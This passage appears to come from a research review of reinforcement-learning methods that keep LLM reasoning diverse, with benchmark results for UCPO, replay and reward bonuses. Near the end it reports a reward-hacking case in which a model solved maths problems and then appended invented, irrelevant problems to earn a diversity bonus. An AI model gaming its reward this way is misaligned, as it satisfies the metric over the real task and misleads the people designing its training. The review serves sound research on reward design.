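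| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 10 points in Pass@64 on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The larger DeepSeek model gained those 10 points, or three problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than the abstract reports, 13.3 points or four problems, though a method that adds an entropy term to the advantages gained one more problem.

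Pass@64 is only indirect evidence of diversity. On any one problem, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts depends only on the total probability of a correct response, not on how many kinds of correct response there are. A higher Pass@64 means the model has some chance of solving more of the problems. If variety on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones, as Song and colleagues found, UCPO could raise Pass@64 indirectly. A more direct measure of diversity is the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. This share rose from 0.150 to 0.218 on AIME problems and from 0.182 to 0.215 on average.

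With a similar aim, Sinha and colleagues divide each response's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In the earlier group of eight, each response with approach A would receive 1/(4/8) = 2 and the one with approach B would receive 1/(1/8) = 8. The average reward is 2, so A's responses have an advantage of zero and only B's has a positive one. Unlike UCPO, this method also works in a group without errors, because the rarer outcome still receives a higher reward.

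On tasks where a program can list every valid answer, models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the answers in three areas, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The method has a drawback when rewards are not all 0 or 1, because it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Two outcomes worth 1 and 0.9 would end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%, although an ordinary learner should always choose the first.

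### Replay

D'Aliberti and colleagues do not change the reward. Each time the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their program stores the response. It then regularly trains the model to reproduce the stored responses, giving each solution equal weight no matter how often the model has found it. The model can therefore retain a solution without having to sample it again.

On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, combining replay with MaxRL, an RLVR algorithm, raised Pass@8 by 90% and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions compared with a variant of GRPO. Some of this improvement may come from MaxRL, but adding replay to either algorithm improved average accuracy and diversity at all three difficulty levels tested.

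In a further test, the model replayed solutions in proportion to how often it had found them. It was about as accurate overall as when it replayed them equally, but its solutions were less diverse. Practising past successes therefore seems to explain the higher accuracy, and practising them equally explains much of the variety.

Replay resembles training towards a reference policy, except that the stored solutions are all correct and their number grows. A penalty for moving away from the base model can preserve only the variety that the base model had. In tests on three kinds of task, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced accuracy, although the penalty did better than replay on two of them. Replay cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds, and it needs a verifier that can tell solutions apart.

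The variety was useful when the task changed. D'Aliberti and colleagues took eight responses from each model and then removed something from the problem, such as one of the colours. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a response among the eight that still worked.

### Bonuses, length and language

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which complicates the use of small secondary rewards. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and four of them earn an extra 0.01. The average reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four responses had been wrong. A bonus of 0.0001 would have almost the same effect. The size of the bonus therefore hardly matters among responses that tie on the main reward, much as in a lexicographic order. This helps if the bonus measures something the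 designer cares about, but a meaningless difference in reward would affect training just as strongly.

Song and colleagues ran into a related problem when they rewarded models for trying new answers. They gave a bonus of 1/√N for a final answer that the model had already given N times. The bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results, so they subtracted a constant such as 0.5 from it. With 0.5 subtracted, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times and a negative one from the fifth time on. When every response in a group is correct, the correctness advantages are all zero, so the bonus alone would train the model away from the right answer once that answer had become common. Song and colleagues therefore set the bonus to zero in such groups.

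A penalty for long responses fails in the opposite case, when every response in a group is wrong. The penalty is then again the only difference between their rewards, so the model learns to fail more quickly on hard questions instead of thinking for longer. When every response is correct, the penalty works as intended and favours the shorter ones. A designer can therefore prevent the problem by applying the penalty only to correct responses.

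While DeepSeek was training its reasoning model R1, the model mixed languages as it worked through problems. The company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Its own comparison showed that this slightly reduced performance, which it accepted because the reasoning became easier to read. If the comparison is right, mixed-language reasoning led to correct answers slightly more often, so the two ways of reasoning did not earn quite equal rewards for accuracy.

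### Correct answers followed by random text

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, describe a secondary reward that broke ties in a way they had not foreseen. They wanted a model to give responses that differ in meaning. Their program represents the meaning of each response in a group as a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates the volume that the vectors span. Similar responses have vectors that point in nearly the same direction and span little volume, so a larger volume earns a higher diversity reward.

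The main experiments use four responses per question and a weight of 1. With these settings, a response earns 0.22 for diversity if all four vectors are identical and 0.69 if they are all at right angles, so greater diversity can add at most 0.47, less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. By the reasoning about small weights, this weight looks fairly safe, since diversity cannot make up for a wrong answer.

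In the first experiment, a model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a main reward that depended only on the final answer and a secondary reward for diversity. The model learned to solve the problem, which earned the main reward, and then to add random or irrelevant text, which raised the diversity reward.

In one example, the model was asked how many coins Gretchen has altogether if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins. It correctly worked out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 in total, and marked 110 as its answer. It then posed a multiple-choice question about the last digit of the sum of the powers of 5 from the first to the 2,005th, and started solving it.

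Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by a measure of how similar the response was to the question, so that text about an unrelated topic would earn less. But the model still earned the reward by adding unnecessary text. When asked for the total hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks over five days, it correctly answered 5. It then made up a new problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a two-minute walk for every meal, and calculated that seven meals require 14 minutes of walking. The extra text mentioned Bobby and minutes, so it was similar enough to the question to be rewarded.

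The model lost none of its main reward in these examples. A correct solution followed by nonsense earns the same main reward as a correct solution alone, so the diversity reward determined which was favored. Ranking the two rewards lexicographically would have had the same result, and giving the diversity reward a smaller weight would have left the incentive in place. The verifier accepted any correct solution with irrelevant text after it, although the designers had thought of the tied responses as different ways to solve the problem.

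Chen and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the verifier with a reward model that scores the whole response, so that the nonsense lowered the main reward. They conclude that rewards based only on the outcome are inherently vulnerable when combined with other objectives. Their case supports the narrower conclusion that a diversity reward should not cover text that the main reward ignores. Song and colleagues' bonus depends only on the final answer, and ModeBench's verifiers identify the solution itself, so adding a paragraph about a dog would earn no extra reward under either. Gai and colleagues' bonus for unlikely correct responses may be more vulnerable, because random text makes any response less likely.

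With the reward model in place, the diversity reward lowered single-response accuracy only slightly at moderate settings. The model trained with plain GRPO solved 76.8% of the GSM8K problems with one response and 87.9% with ten, while the version trained with the diversity reward solved 76.3% and 91.2%. At the setting that most favoured diversity, the model solved only 63.5% with one response but 91.3% with ten.

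The method also increased variety in a task without a correct answer. Asked 100 times to recommend a city to visit, a model trained with GRPO chose Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The model trained for diversity named eleven cities, most often Budapest (45 times). When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the average distance between pairs of responses, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations, because that average can be high even when the responses form two groups of near-identical answers.
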